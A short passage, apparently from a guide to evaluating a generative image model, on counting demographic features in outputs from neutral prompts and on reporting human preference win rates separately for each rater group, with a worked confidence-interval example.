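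A developer can check for these effects by using prompts that don't describe the person's appearance, such as "a photo of a doctor", and counting apparent age, gender and skin tone in a few hundred outputs before and after training. The human comparison should also include people like the intended users, with results reported separately for each group. An overall win rate of 58% might combine 70% in one group of raters with 46% in another. With 100 comparisons in each group, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 61% to 79% and 36% to 56%. That would be enough to show that the groups differ, but not that the second group prefers the original model.
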